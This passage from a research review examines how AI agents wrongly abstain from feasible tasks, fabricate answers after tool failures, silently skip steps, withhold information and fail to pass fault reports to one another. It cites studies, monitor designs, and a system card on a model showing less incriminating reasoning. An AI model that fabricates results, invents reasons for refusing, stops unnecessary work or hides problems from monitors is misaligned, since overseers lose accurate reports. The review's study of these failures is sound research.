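| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8% | 29.1% | 40.7% |

Cautionary prompts helped the two models that were too eager to act but harmed Opus overall. The strict version cut the share of ordinary tasks Opus completed from 76.1% to 56.4%. Adding a strict warning to every agent's prompt may therefore cause false abstentions in the best-behaved agents.

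The other models' rates of false abstention can be calculated from two statistics in the same study. The first, $d'$, measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task, and the second, $c$, measures its bias against abstaining. The rate is $\Phi(-c - d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula gives rates of roughly 5% to 24% for the 17 models, with a median of about 14%, and matches the three published rates to within half a percentage point.

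Not all of these are cases of an agent wrongly believing that it can't do something. In one, Opus had a complete order ID and still asked for the customer's account ID, which it didn't need. In another, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined because a record had the status "disputed", although two other fields in it showed that the dispute was over. A few of the tasks are probably also flawed, since annotators rated only 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed.

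These figures also cover only stated abstentions, but the scoring rules allow a rough estimate of the silent ones. An agent fails an ordinary task either by abstaining in its reply or by leaving out the required action without refusing or asking a question in its reply. Subtracting the completed tasks and the stated abstentions from 100% leaves about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5% for Opus. Only half of the tasks require an action, so the rate among those could be twice as high. These may be the closest available figures to a rate of silent skips on feasible tasks, but they also include false successes and botched attempts, and they do not show why the agent left the action out.

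Agents were also often silent when stopping was the right decision. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained, they took no harmful action but gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Among the runs in which the agent held back, Opus was silent in about 8% and Kimi K2.5 in about 42%. If agents are equally silent about limits they only imagine, how likely they are to report this kind of fault would depend heavily on the model.

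### Overconfidence and the opposite error

Agents' readiness to continue fits earlier findings about their confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments, mostly on models older than those in FeasiGen and AgentAbstain, and found that every model they tested was overconfident.

In one experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All overestimated how many they would solve, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. In another, models worked on 499 software repair tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls, and gave a new estimate after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*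 (2026) also reports overconfidence in agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

The remaining experiment offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. The model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the researchers chose contracts so that it could complete about half. Each model could see its earlier decisions and results. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the conference version of the study, attributes improvements like this to greater risk aversion.

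Sonnet must therefore have declined some contracts that it could have completed. If a model accepts exactly half of the contracts offered on these terms and earns an average of $P$ dollars per offer, it declines a share $0.5 - P$ of the contracts it could have completed. At a profit of 20 cents per offer, the share would be 30%. The model also learned the outcome of a contract only if it accepted, so it never got evidence that a refusal was wrong. Similarly, an agent that declines a task because of a false note in its memory gets no evidence that the note is wrong.

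An overconfident model can also wrongly believe that it is unable to do something. Barkan and colleagues asked about skill, whereas B's mistake is about access. It could write a good invoice but wrongly believes that it has no way to send it. Overconfidence might even make this worse, if an agent that overrates its coding is also too sure that a tool is missing. In Liu and colleagues' cases, the same Opus model that asked for an unnecessary account ID had elsewhere cleared a user's activity history without first asking what "clear" meant.

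Researchers have also had more reason to look for overconfidence, because an agent that deletes the wrong files causes visible damage. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work on models' awareness of their own capabilities as limited. Direct measurements of how often agents wrongly decline feasible tasks are even rarer, and the main ones come from AgentAbstain and from Paturi and colleagues.

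### The false stop rate

The missing measure is the false stop rate, the counterpart of FeasiGen's false continue rate:

$$\text{false stop rate} = P(\text{agent gives the task up as impossible} \mid \text{task is feasible})$$

It counts both false abstentions and silent false stops, in which the agent gives up a feasible task without reporting it.

Because most tasks that companies assign are feasible, a modest false stop rate can matter more than a high false continue rate. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 tasks are feasible, and that an agent wrongly stops on 10% of those and wrongly continues on 20% of the 50 impossible ones. It then abandons 95 tasks it could have done and persists with only 10 it couldn't. Of its 135 stops, about 70% are mistakes.

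An experiment to measure the false stop rate could start from FeasiGen's original tasks. Several models have already completed them, so they are feasible, and the list of critical tools shows which calls to look for in the trace. Each task would run unchanged and in several altered versions, each with one small change to test a different way that a false belief might form.

| Possible cause | Alteration to the task |
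|---|---|
| The agent doesn't search for a tool | Move the critical tool from the visible list to a searchable catalogue |
| The agent takes one error as permanent | Return a permission error on the first call and let later calls succeed |
| The agent misuses the tool | Require an ID that the agent must look up first |
| The agent reads its role as a ban | Describe a narrower job without forbidding anything |
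| The agent trusts an old note | Add a false memory that the tool is unavailable |

The task remains feasible in all of these versions, so the alteration causes any increase in stops over the unchanged task. The experiment should also include the impossible versions, because otherwise an agent that never stops would look ideal. It should not ask for a STOP signal, since that would prompt the agent to report a limit it might otherwise not have mentioned. Each run should contain several tasks, because if an agent had only one, its omission from the summary would be hard to miss.

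For each feasible task, the experimenters would check the files, records and messages for the completed work, look in the trace for calls to the critical tool, and read the agent's report. A case counts as a silent false stop if the work is missing and the agent neither made a serious attempt at it nor reported the omission. An agent that called the tool correctly and got a wrong result has failed in some other way. Some cases will remain unclear, because the trace may not show why the agent skipped the work, and an agent asked afterwards might make up a plausible reason.

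The experimenters could directly test whether an agent corrects a stale belief on its own, and how long that takes, by planting the false note once, leaving the tool working, and counting the sessions until the agent tries the tool again. An operator could force the same test in a deployed system with a capability probe, a small harmless task that makes the agent use the tool.

The experiment would need many tasks. With 500 feasible tasks and an actual false stop rate of 5%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If 300 tasks produced no silent stops, the actual rate could still be as high as 1%. Running the same 30 tasks ten times would not replace 300 different tasks, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

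Planner and executor pairs should be tested on the same feasible tasks. If Qwen3.5-122B as a planner also approves nearly all of those tasks, its 2.6% false continue rate reflects better judgment. If it rejects a third of them, a company that adopted it would waste fewer tokens but leave many feasible tasks undone.

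## Experiments on what agents say when a tool fails or information is missing

When an agent meets an obstacle, such as a tool that returns garbled data, it has to recognize the problem and then mention it. These are the second and third steps that determine the reporting probability. In several experiments, researchers created such obstacles on purpose and recorded what agents did next. They tested agents working alone, so the results show whether an agent reports a problem but not whether an orchestrator would pass the report on.

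### A tool that returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a tool that always fails. Each of its 1,024 questions asks for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as a bank account balance. The model must call the tool on its first turn and may call it again on the next two, but every call returns the same unusable result. The model has no other way to find the value, so the only honest answer is that the tool did not provide it.

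The tool fails in eight ways. Two of them, a timeout and a server error, return the status "error". The other six return "ok" even though the value is missing, out of date or unreadable.

A larger model then labelled each answer. An honest report gives no value and gives the tool failure as the reason. A fabrication gives an invented value or presents the garbled one as the answer. An unfaithful refusal gives no value but invents a reason, such as a rule against disclosing balances. Fabrications and unfaithful refusals both count as dishonest. Another label, for answers that give a value with a warning, applied to only one of 5,111 responses.

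The main results come from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 688 of the questions. With a neutral prompt, 10.2% of its answers were dishonest. With an instruction to base its answer on the value from the tool, the rate was 14.1%. With prompts that ship with three popular frameworks for building agents, the rates were 12.1% (smolagents), 13.4% (LlamaIndex) and 24.7% (CrewAI). CrewAI's prompt has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its high rate. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers ran CrewAI and LlamaIndex in a simpler setup.

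The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt. The table shows the rates for the prompt that gave 14.1% overall.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "REDACTED" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
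| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The overall rate averages these eight equal groups, so it depends on the mix of failures the researchers chose. For the six unmarked failures alone, the rate is 18.8%. If 1% of an agent's tool calls failed in one of these six ways, and the agent answered dishonestly at that rate, the chance of at least one dishonest answer in 50 calls would be about 9%.

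Some of the responses counted as fabrications, such as "The balance is REDACTED", would be obviously wrong to a human reader, but an orchestrator that copies the value into a ledger might not detect the problem.

### When the agent invents a reason

An unfaithful refusal looks like a false abstention. For example, the agent reports that it can't access account balances, when in fact it has a tool for this that failed.

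The invented reason matters for silent skipping because it can outlast the failure. A human who reads it mistakes the fault for a limit, and so has no reason to repair the tool. If the orchestrator saves it to a shared memory, or somebody copies it into a settings file, it can give other agents a false incapacity belief, even if the tool works again within a minute. Sethi and colleagues did not test this sequence, but it is one way an ordinary tool failure could lead to a case like agent B's.

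Invented reasons were rare in the experiment. They appeared in at most 1.7% of answers (12 of 688) with the neutral prompt and in only one answer with the prompt that relied on the tool's value.

Invented refusals are also easy to overcount. Another 336 questions were outside the tool's stated purpose, so refusals that cited this limit were accurate. The judging model still labelled some of them as invented. A human annotator checked ten of those labels and confirmed none. Someone who finds "I can't do that" in a trace should therefore check the tool's description before concluding that the agent was wrong.

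### Giving the agent a place to report failure

Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts that ship with nine agent frameworks and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. They then wrote an instruction to fill this gap. It requires the model to begin its answer with a line that gives the retrieval status as either OK or FAILED, and lists the kinds of result that count as a failure. (The researchers call this a single sentence, although it is several lines long.)

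With this instruction added, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. On the same 688 questions, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Two other instructions told the model to check the result but gave it no status to declare. With those instructions, 4.5% and 6.5% of answers were dishonest.

The effect was smaller with the framework prompts. On the half of the domains held out for testing, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%, LlamaIndex's from 13.4% to 3.6%, and smolagents' from 12.1% to 5.8%. These roughly twofold to fivefold reductions are still large for a change that takes so little effort.

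The researchers conclude that the model needed a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the instruction also lists bad results (errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape) that closely match the failures in the test. Some of the improvement may come from this list, and if so, the improvement would be smaller for failures not on it.

A more serious gap is that every tool result in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always declared FAILED would get a perfect score. The tests of FeasiGen's planners had the same problem. Before adding the instruction to every agent, an operator should check how often it makes an agent declare FAILED when the tool has worked.

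The status line also helps with monitoring. When the model declared FAILED, the judge labelled the answer honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases. A simple text search can find the answers that lack the line.

### Partial data in longer tasks

A job with several steps is harder to handle than a single question with one missing value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a more realistic test with real files and permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The test has 8 tools, 9 types of fault and 30 tasks, and each task has an alternative route to the correct answer.

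The fault appears when the agent first makes a particular call. A timeout, a network error or a locked database has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry. The other faults are permanent, so the agent must find another route or report that the data is unavailable. The researchers ran four models 525 times each with faults. Another model then compared the final answers with the correct ones.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | "Honest failure" |
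|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate does not reliably predict how it fails.

The worst fault returned partial or altered data without an error, and it led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 instead of $48,750. The fabrication rate is probably higher among runs where the data was actually damaged, because the 38.3% includes runs where the fault never fired or had nothing to change. If all the fabrications came from runs with damaged data, the rate among those runs would be about 56%.

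Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a partial or malformed result appeared, the agent repeated the call at most once. To test whether the content of the result was responsible, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, in about 20% when it returned an empty result, and in 16% when it returned an explicit denial.

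Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This comparison overstates the link between retrying and fabrication, because a partial result doesn't visibly fail, so all runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When a permission or login was denied, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, however often they retried.

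"Fabrication" is also a harsh word for some of these answers. An agent that adds up the rows it received and claims they were all the rows is wrong, but it hasn't invented any data.

Cut-off data was the least harmful unmarked failure in Sethi and colleagues' tool-failure test, but one form of the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues'. The results probably differ because the response in the first test ended before the requested value, which made the gap obvious, while the remaining rows in the second looked like a complete table.

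They also differ on marked errors. With the prompt in the table above, Gemini never fabricated after a timeout or server error, but Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 14.7% of runs with a timeout and 15.3% of runs with a denied permission. In a longer task, the agent usually has other files and results it can use to assemble an answer. Marking a failure clearly therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee an honest report.

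### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent's trace. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each later step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool result and recalculates sums, averages and counts. The monitor's model checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

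Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Using code seems to matter. In an early version, the monitor's model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because there was no error to trigger it. The code could not help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. A tool that reported how many rows it should have returned would reveal that rows were missing before any model had to judge the result.

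Telling the agent to report unavailable data and never invent values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when a permission was denied, but fabrication stayed at about 40% when the data was partial. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised overall fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers. Apparently, written reasoning gives the agent a chance to detect a problem, and the instruction helps only after the agent has detected one.

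### Do agents ask for missing information?

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified 300 programming and database tasks so that the instructions for each contain three to five gaps. For example, a task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other gaps are ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements.

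The agent has a tool for asking a human questions. Another language model plays the human and supplies the missing information only if the question targets one of the gaps. Most gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task.

The table gives results for the database tasks. A model passes if one of its three attempts succeeds.

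| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

None of these four passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. GPT-5.5 did better in a later ranking, passing 32% of the programming tasks and 29% of all tasks. It asked questions about 53% of the gaps.

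The pass rates somewhat exaggerate the problem because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 53% chance of closing each of four gaps would close all four in only 8% of attempts. The share of gaps an agent asks about is a better guide to whether it would report an obstacle, and GPT-5.5 asked about roughly half.

Some of the failures are close to silent skips. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, dropped the word "mentorship" without comment and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues classify this as submitting despite clear evidence that the output is wrong, and they stress how often Claude did it. The counts are small, though. When Claude had nobody to ask, this behaviour accounted for 9 of its 20 alignment failures (their term for pursuing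 the wrong goal or submitting work known to be bad). When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex had 11 of 35 and 12 of 34, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to Claude.

OpenAI claims progress on this skill in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Astra is supposed to fill routine gaps from context and ask when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it is meant to make sensible assumptions on minor matters and wait on important ones. The HiL-Bench ranking doesn't include Astra, so it offers no independent check of these claims. How useful this behavior is to an operator would depend largely on whether Astra lists the assumptions it made.

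### Skipping a step that can't be done

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest published example of a skipped step. The researchers ran agents on tasks with a flaw, stopped each run as soon as the agent had enough information to see the flaw, and asked various models for the next action. A judging model then decided whether the action was consistent with what the agent had seen.

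In one task, the agent had to order six laptops with a configuration option that did not exist. It set the quantity to six and clicked "Order Now" without mentioning the option. Its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found this to be typical of such skips, and they attribute the skips to a general weakness in following instructions. The agents had an action for reporting that a task was infeasible.

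Agents also reported success too early. One had to ask a colleague about a software issue, and the colleague replied with a question. The agent overlooked the reply and declared the task complete.

In tasks with an unachievable goal, models chose an action that contradicted the evidence in 35% to 65% of cases. These cases include clicking buttons that don't exist and choosing the wrong column, and the researchers give no separate rate for skips. Their judging model agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time. Each test ends after one action, so an agent that clicked "Order Now" might have mentioned the missing option afterwards. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the example is now more useful than the rates.

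### A habit from training or a missing signal?

One explanation for agents' silence is that training rewards them for looking finished. Trinh and colleagues point out that common benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as an answer based on a careful question. Suppose that training works the same way, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an honest report of failure, and a penalty of $w$ for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability $g$ of being right, it earns more than the honest report on average when

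$$g > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right, but with a penalty of 1, it should guess only if it is more likely right than wrong.

The rival explanation is that the agent received no sign of the failure. Most of the evidence from the tool-failure studies supports this explanation. Dishonest answers almost disappeared when the tool marked its error, and fabrication fell by more than half when Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with a denial. Instructing agents to be honest made no difference when the data was partial, as expected if they hadn't noticed the fault. The unmentioned laptop option also fits this explanation, although in that case the information was on the screen.

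A missing signal can't explain why an agent writes that a task is impossible and then submits a result anyway, or fabricates after a clear permission error. A trained habit of finishing is a better explanation. Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can change the behaviour. They rewarded Qwen3 32B with 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a bonus for covering more of the missing information. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. This doesn't prove that earlier rewards caused agents to stay silent about problems, since training can also teach a skill the model never had.

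Neither explanation fully fits the effect of the status line in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. Most of the dishonest answers disappeared when the line was added, even though it contained no new information about the particular tool result. The model must have been able to recognize most of the bad results, but it did not check, or did not report what it found, until the prompt required it. Training may have created the tendency to answer, and a prompt that provides no alternative to answering may trigger it.

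Unmarked failures probably account for more of the wrong answers in these two tool studies than any tendency of the models to make their work look finished. Unmarked failures are also easier to fix, because an operator can change what a tool returns without retraining a model.

Agent B's case resembles an unmarked failure. The wrong line in its settings file looks valid, and B accepts it on first reading, just as other agents accepted half a table. If the comparison holds, telling B to be honest about problems would help little.

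An agent's written reasoning can help separate the two explanations. If the reasoning mentions an obstacle that the final report omits, the agent recognized the problem and failed to report it. If neither mentions the obstacle, the agent probably never noticed it. This second inference may be getting less reliable, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how often Astra fails to report a broken tool. OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

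### Why these are not rates of silent skipping

Unlike a fabrication, a silent skip leaves no answer to check, and the scoring in both tool-failure studies hides it. Sethi and colleagues include runs without an answer in the total but don't count them as dishonest. Kaynar and colleagues use a single category, honest failure, for agents that explain that the data is unavailable, give no result or produce no answer at all. This category contains 37.1% of their runs. Silent skips could make up any share of it, so the published figures don't show whether they are more common than fabrications.

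Liu and colleagues counted silent runs separately in AgentAbstain. Kaynar and colleagues have released their annotated traces, so a reader could do the same here without new experiments by dividing the honest failures into those that name the obstacle, those that merely lack a result, and those with no answer. But each run has only one task, so the traces can't show how often an agent with forty invoices to send would leave one out and still return a report that looks complete.

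## Experiments on whether news of a fault spreads between agents

In the invoice example, agent A's report exposed the false line in the settings file, but agent B continued to treat it as true. The discovery could help B only if someone passed it on, B accepted it, and the result a human received reflected it. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly with ordinary facts rather than faults.

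### When sharing costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents pass on information when doing so should be easy. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. Senders keep a copy of what they send. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

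A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completed 204 tasks per run, which is used as the maximum. To tell whether agents were unable to do the work or were withholding information, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to send it. With automatic replies, the system answers every request, and the agents only have to ask and submit. If a model does well with automatic replies but badly with automatic requests, it can evidently do the work, so its agents must be failing to send information.

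| Model | Share of maximum | Requests answered | Share with automatic requests | Share with automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 behaved like a model that withholds, and about 39% of its private reasoning entries mention withholding or bargaining. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep what it needed, although it would have lost nothing by sending. When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled to about 49% of the maximum.

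The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests when they made the requests themselves, yet Yadav and colleagues class it with o3 because it performed so badly when requests were automatic. It's hard to see why agents that merely withhold would produce less when they receive more requests. Workload is a likelier explanation. The perfect program exchanged about 1,570 messages per run and o3-mini's agents only about 450, so the agents may have failed to keep up once the system requested everything.

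News of a fault would probably spread less readily than these results, all from 2025 models, suggest. B can't ask A for a correction if B doesn't know that anything is wrong, and no directory lists who has discovered which fault, so A would have to volunteer the news. Without the bonus, only Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more pieces than other agents had requested, so at least some of its agents volunteered information. Some other models did the same when offered the bonus. A bonus for fault reports might work too, but it would also reward false alarms unless somebody confirmed each report first.

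### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which agents have to volunteer what they know. Groups of four Claude agents discuss two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then vote. The facts all four share favour the worse option, but individual agents also hold private facts that should be enough to show the other is better. Human groups often fail such tasks because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

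Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of agents in Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. In groups of the other models, a majority did so in 17% to 36% of episodes. If four agents voted at random, the better option would win a majority (three or four votes) 31% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so the models could weigh the evidence but the groups failed to combine it.

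The scores don't show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or shared them and were ignored. An operator would need to know which, because requiring agents to report what they find would help only in the first case.

Debates between agents provide more evidence about ignored information, because every agent automatically sees the others' answers and reasons. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, three to seven agents each answered a question alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to four more rounds. In 300 of the 3,211 failed debates (9%), agents ignored a relevant tool result that was available, left it out of the debate, or didn't share it with an agent that needed it. The study uses one label for all of these, so the 9% doesn't measure how often agents withheld results. A separate label for poor information sharing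 applied to only 29 debates, whereas agents ignored a useful correction or warning in 494.

A debate can succeed even when agents ignore a tool result. Errors with tools or evidence were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%). The main difference was that agents in 60% of the failed debates kept a wrong interpretation after a better one had been offered, compared with 8% of the successful debates. The real gap may be smaller, because the labelling model's prompt presupposed failure for the failed debates but not for the successful ones.

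After agents in a debate had agreed too early, they ignored a tool result 2.8 times as often as agents at the same stage of other debates. The researchers warn that this correlation doesn't establish cause and effect, but it suggests that an agent should report a fault before the others settle on an answer.

Correct minorities also prevailed less often in larger groups. Among the study's cases where an initially correct minority either prevailed over a wrong majority or was overridden, the minority prevailed in 41% with three agents, 22% with five and 12% with seven. The larger groups also contained additional models, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, a company shouldn't assume that adding agents makes one correct report more likely to prevail.

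Similarly, an agent can openly report that it has no answer and still have no effect on the result. Almost half of the debates contained at least one blank or "unknown" answer. Among failed debates with seven agents, 37% included an abstention from which the group never recovered a real answer, compared with 21% of other failed debates.

### Omissions that pass from one role to the next

When agents work in sequence, each may see only what the previous one handed over. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tracked omissions through such sequences. The study ran seven agent frameworks, four with teams of agents and three with a single agent, on 150 programming tasks that required secure code. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

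The researchers call a failure silent if the code passes the available tests but still contains a security weakness. Automatic checks flagged 252 cases among 1,030 usable traces, and a manual review confirmed 170. In 82 of these, the agent had left out a protection that the task required. These omissions occurred within finished work, so they resemble skipped steps more than skipped tasks.

In one team, the planner split a request into reading a file and formatting the reply, but left out restricting which files a user could open. The engineer agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code because it checked only that the code worked, not that it was secure. No agent had a report of the missing step to pass on to the others.

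Of the 115 silent failures in teams, 87 followed one of three such patterns, in which a flaw that arose in planning or design got past a reviewer. This doesn't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because the collection leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught and had fixed. As a rough comparison, teams had silent failures in about 19% of their runs and single agents in about 12%. For omissions alone, the figures are 9% and 6%. Teams may have had higher rates because they produced more code that passed the tests and so could count as a silent failure, but these figures give no sign that their reviewers made omissions rarer.

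If a planner wrongly dropped the invoices from its plan, a reviewer that compared the finished work with the plan would find nothing missing. To catch the omission, the reviewer would have to compare the work with the human's original request.

Sometimes the next agent receives the news but rejects it. One design that *MAESTRO* tested has an executor that does the work and a "replanner" that decides whether the job is finished. In some runs, the executor found the correct answer, but the replanner kept rejecting it until the run timed out, so the user never received the answer even though it was in the system's trace.

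### Agents that make the same mistakes

Bai and colleagues also found that their seven frameworks often failed in the same way on the same task. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced code with the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. On four tasks, six of the seven did so.

If each framework had failed independently at the overall rate of 16%, three or more frameworks would have failed on about 13 tasks, and the chance of even one task on which six failed would have been under 2%. By a rough estimate from the published counts, once one framework had failed on a task, another chosen at random had at least a 35% chance of failing on it in the same way.

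Much of this could come from the tasks, since some are harder than others and every framework got the same text. The researchers also note that they used only one model, so they can't say how much it contributed. Either way, an operator can't make two agents independent by giving them different frameworks if they still share a model and a task description.

Anthropic reports similar behaviour among copies of one model. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing agents that share a problem and don't spread the news, but Anthropic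 doesn't say how many failures or warnings there were.

Using different models within a team might help, but the evidence here doesn't settle it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests that agents in one-model teams share blind spots. However, its appendix states that the one-model and mixed teams answered different questions, so the researchers don't compare them.

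### Using one agent to check another

An operator who gets a report from agent A might check it against agent B. If B has reported nothing, A may seem mistaken. The strength of that inference depends on whether the two agents make false reports independently.

Suppose that any real fault would affect both agents. The operator can update the odds that A's report is true by multiplying them by

$$\frac{P(\text{B's response} \mid \text{the fault is real})}{P(\text{B's response} \mid \text{A's report is false})}$$

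With the earlier figures (a 20% chance of a fault, a 90% chance of reporting a real one and a 10% chance of a false alarm), A's report alone has a 69% chance of being true. The table shows what B's response adds. In the last column, A's and B's false alarms share a cause, such as the same wrong line in a settings file, 80% of the time.

| B's response | Chance the fault is real, independent false alarms | Chance the fault is real, mostly shared false alarms |
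|---|---|---|
| B also reports it | 95% | 71% |
| B stays silent | 20% | 56% |

If the agents share their mistakes, agreement between them adds almost no evidence. Two agents that both report having no invoicing tool may only have read the same false line. Silence is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If B reports only 10% of real faults and never raises false alarms, its silence lowers the chance of a fault from 69% to 67%. In that case the operator learns much more by having B use the tool than by counting how many agents have reported a fault.

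When a large team of agents reports no problems, that is reassuring only about the parts that some agent checked. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code used about a quarter as many tokens and found only 21, but the group of 45 had missed 9 of those. Its members chose where to look, so they may never have examined the code that contained those 9 flaws.

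### Does one agent's report silence the others?

People are often slower to help in an emergency when others are present. One explanation for this bystander effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to someone else to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) treats such diffusion as one way a team of agents can go wrong even if each member behaves well on its own.

There is little direct evidence on whether agents show the bystander effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) placed agents in groups of two, three and six while somebody nearby had an epileptic seizure. The researchers tried and failed to reproduce the human effect, because nearly 100% of their agents took responsibility at every group size. In an added experiment with ranks, some leaders passed the responsibility to others by giving orders. A seizure is an obvious emergency,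 and a model's training data will include many accounts of what a good bystander does. A line in a settings file gives no such cue, so this result can't rule out the effect for faults.

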